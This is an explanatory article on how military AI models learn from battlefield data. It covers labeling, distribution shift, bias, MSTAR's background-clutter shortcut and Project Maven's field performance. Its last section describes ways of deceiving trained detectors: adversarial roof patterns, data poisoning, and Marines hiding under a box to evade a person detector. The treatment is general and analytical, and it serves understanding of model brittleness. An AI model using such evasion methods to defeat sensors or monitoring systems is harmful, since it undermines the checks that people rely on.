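# Battlefield data as training material for military AI, and the behavior models learn from it

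## What battlefield data is and how a model learns from it

Battlefield data consists of the records that armed forces make during operations, such as drone video, sensor logs, strike reports and intercepted communications. Armies have long kept these records for intelligence and archives. They now also use them to train AI models, which are programs that work from patterns in examples instead of rules written by a programmer. A model trained this way may pick out vehicles in a video feed, steer a drone over the last stretch to its target or summarize a day's radio traffic for a commander's staff. Its strengths and mistakes depend heavily on which records it was trained on and how people labeled them.

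### Kinds of battlefield data

The war in Ukraine has produced an unusually full public picture of battlefield data. Ukrainian forces gather tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The imagery ranges from satellite pictures to low-altitude footage from small commercial drones. For sound, the Zvook network uses microphones and curved acoustic mirrors to detect drones and cruise missiles at altitudes where radar works poorly. The text includes intercepted Russian conversations, chat messages between Ukrainian soldiers and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Operators watching drone feeds also mark destroyed vehicles and artillery strikes on a digital map and attach a screenshot to each entry.

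Most of this is little use for training a detector, a model that finds and names objects in an image, until somebody labels what each recording contains. Labeling has become an industry. Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, offers labeled collections of optical, radar and infrared imagery and of foreign-language audio. In 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, gave it a labeling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, as DefenseScoop reported in *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026).

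### One frame, from the camera to the model

A reconnaissance drone might film a tank half hidden by a line of trees. At 30 frames a second, an hour of filming yields 108,000 still images. The altitude, the lens, the season and the quality of the radio link determine how many pixels the tank fills and how sharp the image is.

The video then goes into storage with its metadata, such as time, place, altitude and camera type. The metadata lets engineers find frames that resemble what a particular drone will film. According to CSIS, Ukraine's defense ministry lets approved manufacturers request footage that matches their product's flight altitude, camera and resolution.

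Each frame then needs a label that identifies what it shows. A person draws a rectangle around the tank and picks a name from a fixed list, so the label consists of a location and a class. The drone-image dataset used in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), for example, has seven classes, including artillery, radar and multiple rocket launchers. Drawing every box on every frame by hand is impractical for most teams. For *Z-FPV-v1*, a dataset of small attack drones that land and lie in wait for a passing vehicle, the team labeled a few key frames by hand, used tracking software to place boxes in the frames between them, and corrected the result. Team members then reviewed every label independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

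The list of class names matters as much as the boxes. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested detectors on non-public footage of battle tanks, howitzers, vans and cars. They merged these into one class, "vehicle", so that they could include models trained on civilian pictures. That is sensible for a comparison, but a detector with only that class could not distinguish a howitzer from a delivery van in the field.

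Before training, engineers set aside part of the labeled footage for testing. They have to split the footage by recording, not by frame, because neighboring frames from one flight are almost identical. A model that has memorized one will score well on the other without having learned anything general. The team behind Ukraine's shared combat-video dataset keeps a separate test collection that includes hard cases, such as the same tank in other colors, under camouflage, in a bush or beneath an anti-drone net.

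If the scores are good enough, the team deploys the model, either on a server that scans incoming video or on a chip aboard the drone. New footage comes back, including scenes where the model missed targets or raised false alarms. People label this footage too, and the team retrains the model.

### Learning by reducing error

A detector is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call weights. For each candidate object in a frame, the network outputs four coordinates for a box and a score between 0 and 1 for every class on the list. A formula, the loss, then measures how far these outputs lie from the label. In a simple version it has two parts:

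loss = error in the box's position + error in the class, where the class error is −ln(p)

Here p is the score the network gave to the class named in the label. If the label is "tank" and the network gave "tank" a score of 0.2, the class error is 1.61. At 0.9, the error is 0.11. Software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight by a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over the whole collection many times; Liezenga and colleagues made 100 passes.

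Training compares the network's output with the label, not with what was actually on the ground. If a labeler has marked an inflatable decoy as a tank, training still pushes the network toward "tank". Training also doesn't separate the object from its surroundings, and it reinforces any feature that lowers the loss. A turret helps predict the label "tank", but so may track marks in snow, a certain kind of tree line, or the way everything looks from 300 meters directly overhead.

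Liezenga and colleagues measured an effect of this sort. They started with detectors trained mostly on everyday photographs and trained copies of them further on VisDrone, a collection of Chinese street scenes filmed from drones. This further training on a smaller, specialized dataset is called fine-tuning. They then ran the original detectors and the copies on 3,316 frames of military footage that no public model could have trained on. The fine-tuned copies did better than the originals on views from the air but worse on views from the ground.

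Camera angle probably has a lot to do with this, but all the aerial test footage came from a site in France with mild weather, and all the ground-level footage came from Norway, much of it presumably in snow. VisDrone also differs from the earlier training photographs in more than angle, since its objects are smaller and its streets are Chinese. The two versions of each model differed only in whether they were fine-tuned on VisDrone, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning changed the results, but not which property of VisDrone was responsible.

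A model's "behavior" is a measurable pattern in its outputs, such as how often a detector misses infantry at night or how often a language model recommends an attack. Anyone with access to the model can measure it by running the model on enough cases. Showing which data caused the pattern requires more evidence, ideally from two models that differ only in the suspected data, and armed forces seldom publish such evidence.

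### Recall, precision and confidence

Recall is the share of real targets that a system finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. Confidence is the score that the model attaches to each alert, and the operator chooses the score below which alerts do not appear. Suppose that ten enemy vehicles stand in the area under watch. One and the same detector might then give these (invented) results:

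| Minimum confidence | Alerts | Correct alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 50% | 83% |

Lowering the confidence threshold for alerts finds more vehicles but also gives the operator more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Operators can assume that alerts with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes on footage similar to what is now coming in.

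Recall and precision are each of little use without the other. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, reports that its system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. This figure is recall, and the ministry doesn't give the system's precision. A system could reach the same recall by flagging many objects that aren't targets, such as bushes. On a live front, the total used to calculate recall can also hardly include targets that nobody ever found.

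False-alarm figures also have to be read carefully. CSIS puts Zvook's rate of false positives at 1.6 percent but does not say what it is a percentage of. If 1.6 percent of the alerts are false, precision is above 98 percent. If the system raises an alarm at 1.6 percent of harmless sounds, a station that picks up a thousand cars and birds for every drone will produce 16 false alarms for every drone it detects.

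Researchers often combine recall and precision into a single score, average precision, which summarizes the trade-off between them across all thresholds. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the labeled box closely enough. Without any training on military footage, the best detector that Liezenga and colleagues tried had an average precision of nearly 30 percent.

### Distribution shift and the two kinds of bias

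All such scores measure performance only on the test footage. Holland Michel wrote in *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, that an autonomous military system may perform differently in use than in testing, and that some of its failures are inevitable and impossible to foresee. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

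Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define the forms of shift in terms of probability, where x is the input, such as an image, and y is the correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. A military example comes from Ukraine, where in early 2022 a volunteer team trained models on footage from fixed roadside cameras to follow Russian columns. Russian forces then retreated from the north, free movement along the roads mostly stopped, and drone footage took over, with new angles, resolutions and object sizes. The correct label for a tank stayed the same, but CSIS records that the roadside models became less useful.

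In a label shift, the class frequencies, p(y), change while each class looks the same as before. This can greatly reduce the precision of an unchanged detector. If the system in the middle row of the table makes four false alerts an hour from wrecks and shadows, regardless of traffic, its precision is 67 percent with ten vehicles an hour. With one vehicle an hour, it finds an average of 0.8 vehicles an hour and still makes four false alerts, so its precision drops to 17 percent.

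Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift, but in practice it needs a different remedy, because changing the threshold can't make a model identify a class that is missing from its list of classes. When a new type of drone appears over Ukraine, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for retraining, and then updates its listening stations remotely. Finally, in a concept shift, the input looks the same but the correct label changes, as it would for a captured tank that now fights for the other side.

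Some mismatches begin when the data is collected. Selection bias is error that arises when some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or kept. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of software that is meant to recognize protected buildings but models them on Western churches. *Z-FPV-v1* probably has a more ordinary selection bias. Its footage comes from clips that people reposted on social media, and a waiting drone that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in one. The best-hidden drones, which matter most to a driver, may therefore be the rarest in the data.

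Label bias is systematic error in the labels, which the model learns as if it were true. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe two hypothetical cases. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status where migrant workers commonly use them, or it might class groups of armed men as targets where people carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. Such errors don't cancel out over a large collection, as scattered labeling mistakes partly do. Ordinary testing will also miss them, because the held-out cases were labeled by the same people under the same assumption, so a model that repeats the error is scored as correct.

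"Bias" in these two terms has its statistical meaning. Blanchard and Bruun contrast that neutral sense with a moral one, the unfair treatment of some group, and note that a skew can be desirable, since a self-driving car trained in London will do better in London. A skew can be bias in both senses when it affects people. For example, Bruun and Bo point out that software for spotting civilians near a target may overlook people in wheelchairs if the training data contained too few of them.

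### Finding targets, navigating and supporting decisions

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should specify which system they mean. Three uses of trained models need separate treatment.

The detector described so far finds targets. A navigation model keeps a drone on course, or on a target that an operator has already picked, when jamming cuts the radio or satellite signal. It matches the camera's images with a map or with previous frames, and it typically fails by losing its position or its lock on the target. A decision-support system sorts information, ranks options or proposes actions for a human commander. Its inputs may include detector output, so an error in a video label can affect a ranked list of targets, where nobody sees the original frame. Bruun and Bo distinguish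 these systems from autonomous weapons, legally and practically, by the human's role: when a weapon selects and engages targets by itself, a misidentification leads directly to harm, whereas bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it.

### Language models: training on a document and reading it

Decision support increasingly involves language models, which vendors advertise for drafting briefings and reports. Their training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word in a huge body of general text. No one has to draw boxes, as they do for a detector, because the label for each position is the word that actually follows. The loss works as before, with p now the score for that word.

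Military material can enter afterwards in two ways. Developers may fine-tune the model on it, which changes the weights. Some now do this with military records. Or a user may include a document with a question, in which case the document becomes part of the model's input and the weights don't change.

If an intercepted order turns out to be a forgery and a staff officer had only given it to the model to read, deleting it from the input removes it from the next answer. If the model was fine-tuned on it, its influence is spread across the weights and mixed with that of all the other training text, so deleting the file changes nothing until somebody retrains the model from an earlier version. However, a model can read a document only if a person or search software supplies it, and a few pages of local doctrine may not outweigh habits from pretraining.

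When a language model recommends a strike, the recommendation may be partly due to the general text used in pretraining, the fine-tuning, or the documents the model was given with the question. The influence of the documents is the easiest to check. A tester can remove them and ask the same question several times, since the answers vary from run to run.

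## From radar test ranges to Project Maven, 1995–2021

For three decades, academic research on recognizing military vehicles by radar has centered on one collection of images, called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced it in 1995 and 1996, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). The images come from planned measurement flights, so they are not strictly battlefield data. However, many teams have trained models on these public images and published the results, which seldom happens with combat footage.

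### How MSTAR was collected

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio echoes, so it works at night and through clouds. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies past a scene, and software combines the echoes received along the flight path into one image. Metal edges and corners usually look bright, and a vehicle casts a dark shadow where it blocks the pulses from reaching the ground. Radar engineers use the term "clutter" for echoes from the surrounding grass and soil.

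The flights took place in September 1995 and November 1996, according to *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023). Most researchers use a version with ten classes, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armored personnel carriers, an air-defense gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels, with one vehicle in the middle and a resolution of about 30 centimeters. The radar captured each vehicle from almost every degree of the compass.

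The standard test separates training images from test images by depression angle, the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) gives the usual split as 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees for training and 3,203 taken at 15 degrees for testing. Two degrees make little difference to a radar image. On level ground, the length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, so a vehicle 2.5 meters high casts a shadow of 8.2 meters at 17 degrees and 9.3 meters at 15 degrees, compared with 2.5 meters at 45 degrees.

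Most test images therefore closely resemble a training image of the same type of vehicle, facing the same way and seen from almost the same angle. Neural networks have scored about 99 percent on this test for several years.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the tests differ. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, counts more than 17 variants of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones. For example, *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) uses the standard test's ten classes and two angles, but only 2,747 training images and 2,426 test images.

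MSTAR has lasted so long partly because replacing it is expensive. A team that wants new radar images has to fly a radar on an aircraft, as *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* points out, whereas anyone can photograph objects with a camera.

### Recognizing a vehicle from the ground around it

In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR because the training and test images share background clutter. The images probably share it because the vehicles stayed parked on the same patches of ground while the aircraft passed at 17 degrees and again at 15, so a program could match the ground instead of the vehicle. The collection details that could confirm this are not public.

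*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews this research and repeats the central experiment with a modern network. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image to zero in both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten classes. Blanking a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels raised accuracy only slightly, to 74.9 percent, so the clue isn't confined to the ground right beside the vehicle.

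This experiment shows that the clutter contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. A network trained on whole images may not use that information, because it can also recognize the vehicle itself. In Shaya's tests, the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5 percent accuracy.

Other studies tested networks trained on whole images. When Belloni and colleagues erased the clutter from the test images, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent it reached when they erased the vehicle instead. Part of both drops may come from the erasing itself, since the network had not been trained on images with blank areas. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing the clutter in the test images with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent. Heiligers and Huizing made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced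 each of their network's answers. The network was 97.6 percent accurate, but it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, shadow and clutter each contributed to a network's score. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added to the image, taken over every possible order of adding the regions. Li and colleagues attribute the network's reliance on clutter to how the data were collected. The training and test sets have similar clutter textures and similar ratios of vehicle echo to clutter, so a network that memorizes clutter lowers its training loss and also passes the test.

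Published results differ on whether removing the background improves a network. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), networks trained on the vehicle alone do significantly better than networks trained on the whole image. In Shaya's runs on the standard MSTAR test, networks trained on the whole image did very slightly better, scoring 99.1 percent against 98.5. This is expected when the test and training images show the same ground, because the network can use the background clutter to help identify the vehicle. Relying on that clutter should hurt performance once the vehicles move somewhere else.

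### New scenes and new angles

Shaya tested this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set of radar images that shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained the network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on other images from those scenes and on images from a factory site, a city and woodland. Random guessing would identify the vehicle type correctly 2.5 percent of the time.

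| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Background clutter made the network less accurate in the new scenes, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost when the scene changed. Most of the loss must have other causes. Some ground also remained in the "vehicle only" images, since Shaya kept a square of 80 pixels and a typical vehicle in this collection fills about 45.

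Pretraining on more radar images did not stop the network from relying on the background. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole MSTAR images it scored 99.1 percent, the same as the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicle removed it scored 79.2 percent, about six points more than the other network. SARATR-X was better at identifying vehicles from the background alone, but the standard test did not show this.

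Differences in depression angle larger than MSTAR's two degrees also reduce accuracy sharply. ATRNet-STAR includes depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on some of these angles and tested them on the others, using 230 training images per class regardless of the number of angles. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained on a single angle averaged between 83 and 89 percent when tested at that angle.

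Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees. When half of its training images came from 15 degrees instead, the score fell to 63.9 percent because fewer images came from the more useful angle. A larger training set might change this result, but Shaya did not test one.

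Another experiment imitated a real army's reference library, which has images of most vehicles from most angles but lacks some. Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15 degrees and tested them on images taken at 60. When the training set had no images at 60 degrees for any vehicle, accuracy was 22.4 percent. Shaya then added training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 vehicles. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 percent, and the networks misidentified 89.5 percent of the images of those ten as one of the 30 vehicles. The networks had apparently learned to associate the steep view with those 30 vehicles, since no others appeared at 60 degrees in training.

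This kind of error is a problem for military users because an army can photograph its own vehicles from any side but may have only a few images of an enemy's newest launcher, all from one angle. A detector could do well on all the vehicles that the library shows at a steep angle and still mislabel the launcher. Shaya proposes a remedy that doesn't require a better network. Because the collection angle of a radar image is known, software can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

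### The story of the network that learned the weather

Textbooks and newspapers usually illustrate this danger with another story, in which the US Army wants a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train it on photographs of a forest with and without tanks, and it performs perfectly on pictures they held back. On new photographs it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

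The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that traces published versions of the story back to the early 1990s, finds no original report. The versions contradict each other on nearly everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The sun shines on the tanks in some versions and on the empty forest in others. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991, and the discovery comes within hours, in a later test or during a demonstration for officers.

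The story most likely came from a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker presented a network that detected tanks in a picture. Fredkin objected that the picture with the tanks had evidently been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suspicion, but someone retelling the episode could easily have presented it as a finding.

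Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on a real project at Philco-Ford to recognize tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A preparatory study from 1962 describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so this system was unlikely to make the mistake in the legend. The lack of a source for the legend doesn't prove that no network ever learned the weather, but nobody should cite the story as a real event.

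The essay then argues that such a failure is less likely today because engineers now standardize image brightness, randomly alter the images during training, and start from networks pretrained on a million or more photographs. Shaya's main MSTAR experiments included all three precautions (contrast adjustment, random flips and shifts, and pretraining), but the network could still identify most vehicles from the ground around them. These precautions remove overall brightness as a clue but leave the texture of the ground intact.

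MSTAR is therefore the better cautionary example, and in one respect a more troubling one. In the legend, a second set of photographs exposes the mistake, but the standard MSTAR test can't, because the test images contain the same clutter as the training images. However, MSTAR is a benchmark, and its history doesn't show that any army fielded a recognizer with this fault.

### Project Maven and the unwatched video

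By the mid-2010s the US military had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (WTKR, 2017), a commentary, states that the military owned more than 11,000 drones and that nobody ever analyzed 99 percent of the video they recorded, but it gives no source for that percentage. Allen (2017) writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that analysts counted cars, people or activities on a screen and typed the counts into a spreadsheet or a slide. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors produced. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the attempt to automate this work, said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on these tasks, according to *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (Government Executive, 2017).

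Project Maven began with a small demonstration. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) reports that a colleague of Marine Colonel Drew Cukor paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense.

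On April 26, 2017, Work founded Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team the narrow first task of providing computer vision to detect and classify objects in drone video and raise alerts, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organize data labeling, find the computing power and connect the results to existing military systems in 90-day stages. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem that had plenty of data and where an occasional failure would not be disastrous.

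### Labeling the first footage

Cukor, who ran the project, said in July 2017 that it would begin with 38 classes of objects, mainly things that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, which reports the speech, does not list them, but press accounts of the first version mention people, cars and types of building. That autumn, Shanahan said the first of three stages would involve relatively few classes and drones, and that both numbers would grow considerably by the third.

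Government analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the video. A commercial labeling company supplied software and training so the department's own workforce could label footage on classified and unclassified networks. Allen reports that people had labeled more than 150,000 images by hand by December 2017, and that the team hoped to reach one million by the end of January.

A collection of 150,000 images is small for the range of conditions it had to cover. Allen lists some of these conditions, including the drone's altitude, the density of objects, the resolution and the viewing angle. If each of these four had five settings that differ enough to affect how a network classifies objects, there would be 625 combinations, with 240 images for each. Spread evenly over 38 classes, this comes to about six images per class and combination, although one image can show several objects. Real footage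 is never spread so evenly, and many combinations would have had no examples.

In *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018), which the military journal Over the Horizon recorded in November 2017, Shanahan said that Project Maven gave the same labeled data to four start-ups and that each built a different algorithm. Some suited drone video, and the team planned to keep the others for other problems. Shanahan also passed on the industry's advice that "Data is everything!" The four results qualify that a little, because the data was the same and the differences between the algorithms had to come from how each company designed and trained its network.

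### First deployments and retraining in the field

The first algorithms went into use in December 2017, on computers that received video from ScanEagles, small drones flown for special operations units. Accounts of the location differ. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) places it at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. Shanahan had said a few weeks earlier that the first users would be special operations units in Africa, and Manson later named Somalia.

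The location matters because the training data consisted of thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Shanahan said after the deployment that the new area looked different, with more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in certain videos. Somalia would fit that description. This was a covariate shift, as described in the previous section, because the surroundings in the images had changed but what counted as a car had not.

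A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Analysts corrected its mistakes, and the team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. After just over a week, accuracy had risen to around 80 percent. Shanahan concluded that the first five days at any new location were essential for adjusting the algorithm.

Kraus gives a much less favorable account, based on Manson's interviews. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found it somewhat useful for detecting people and vehicles. During one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

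Both sets of figures can be true, because "accuracy" may refer to different things. Suppose a video shows 100 real objects, and the detector correctly names 80 of them but also raises 100 false alerts. Someone who checks the real objects is measuring recall and will report 80 percent. Someone who checks the alerts is measuring precision and will find that 100 out of 180, or 56 percent, are wrong. An operator who has to look at every alert mostly notices precision. The official figures also came from the period and place in which the team was retraining the software. They show that local footage helped there, but they are weak evidence of how the improved version would have done at the next location.

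*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, mentions false alerts in which the software labeled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees as people and rocks as buildings. The reviews don't explain these errors, but the errors suggest that the training footage included too little empty terrain and sky. A detector learns to ignore clouds and rocks only if the footage contains many of them without boxes, because the loss then penalizes any box the detector puts around them. A labeling effort that concentrates on frames with interesting objects will include too few of these examples, especially from kinds of terrain the archive doesn't cover.

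Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. By then its algorithms were also processing text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and surveillance balloons. Shanahan expected an algorithm to be obsolete or less useful after about six months, so the project depended on companies to keep its algorithms up to date. Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

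In the same year, the project began training models on satellite photographs, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarizes a Bloomberg report on one exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the system could pass a target from an image to a weapon, but one correct detection isn't enough to estimate how many tanks the program would miss or how many other objects it would mistake for tanks.

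### The Air Force's confident mistake

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test in which an experimental target recognizer failed with no indication that it was failing. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

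Simpson blamed the training data, which lacked the steep view. This is plausible because in Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy fell to a similar level, about 26 percent, when the training and test angles differed by 45 degrees. But those experiments used radar images of civilian vehicles, and in the Air Force test the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles in view all changed at once. Simpson's account doesn't separate their effects, and it omits the number of test images and the criteria for a correct answer.

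The high confidence arises because training corrects a network's scores only on images from the training collection. Nothing in the basic procedure lowers the scores for a view the network has never seen. If the steep image shares some features with one class, the network may give that class a high score because no other class matches better.

Such a failure also prevents the operator from filtering out errors with the confidence threshold, their main control. If right and wrong answers both score around 0.9, raising the threshold removes both. An operator who trusted the scores would expect about 10 errors in 100 alerts but get about 75.

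Training data from more angles is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to get for military targets. Developers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians and streetlights, but military developers can't arrange to film a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from every side. The aviation researcher Missy Cummings, whose 2020 report Defense One cites, describes the result as brittleness, meaning that a model trained on plenty of images from one vantage point and few from others fails outside that range.

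Some researchers try to fill the gaps with synthetic images, which software calculates from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. The SAMPLE dataset, for instance, pairs measured radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicles, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. It covers only headings from 10 to 80 degrees and depression angles from 14 to 17 degrees. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* notes that a vehicle in the field may differ considerably from the three-dimensional model used in training. A real tank may carry extra armor, fuel drums or a layer of mud, so good results on well-matched pairs probably overstate how well a classifier will perform in the field.

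### Tanks in snow

Bloomberg reported the best-known comparison between Maven and people in 2024, and the Kyiv Independent repeats the figures in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine’s battlefields*. Soldiers using various types of imagery identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow.

Missing training data is again the likely explanation. The project had started with footage of desert and scrub, and snow changes much of what a detector can use by covering parts of a vehicle's outline, brightening the ground and making tracks stand out. Without enough labeled winter footage, training does not correct a network's reliance on clues that work only on bare soil. This remains an inference, because Maven had been collecting data for years by then and the published figures come without a description of the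 training set.

The comparison also lacks the soldiers' score in snow, which would help to interpret it. If their score also dropped sharply, part of Maven's drop came from pictures that were harder to read. If it stayed near 84 percent, the winter images contained enough information and the model had not learned to use it. It is also unclear how often the soldiers and Maven each reported a tank where there was none.

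Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. Maven's budget is classified, and Kraus notes that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The armed forces have also had time to retrain or replace the models behind the 2017, 2021 and 2024 scores. Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, which all US combatant commands use for intelligence and operations, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Computer-vision models still mark possible targets in its satellite and drone feeds, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a function that lets people validate labels assigned by other Maven models.

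## Deceiving trained systems, 2017–2026

Snow and unfamiliar terrain probably lowered Maven's accuracy. An enemy can cause the same kind of distribution shift on purpose, and the effect is usually worse. Weather changes without regard to the detector, so over a season the model receives a mixture of easy and hard images. An enemy can look for the feasible change to the scene that produces the highest loss and, once it finds a kind of image the model handles badly, present it every time.

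Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a car detector on pictures from a fixed camera above a side street. Its average confidence for the cars was 0.83 in unaltered pictures. Simulated snow, rain, fog and lighting changes lowered this to 0.63, still above the usual alert threshold of 0.5. In otherwise unchanged pictures, the team digitally added a pattern designed to defeat the detector to the car roofs, which lowered its confidence to 0.14.

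All of this deception happens while the model is in use. It changes what the sensor records but not the model's weights, so the detector works again once the pattern is gone. Data poisoning plants false or altered examples in the training data so that the model learns something wrong. That damage is in the weights and usually lasts until somebody retrains the model without the bad examples.

### The Marines test

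The best-known test of deceiving a trained system while it was running required no technical skill. Paul Scharre describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account from Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad in a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win.

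Eight Marines tried to evade the system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, another two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, and none of the Marines looked like that. Their own squad had apparently produced the training data, so they could guess what was missing from it, an advantage an enemy would often lack.

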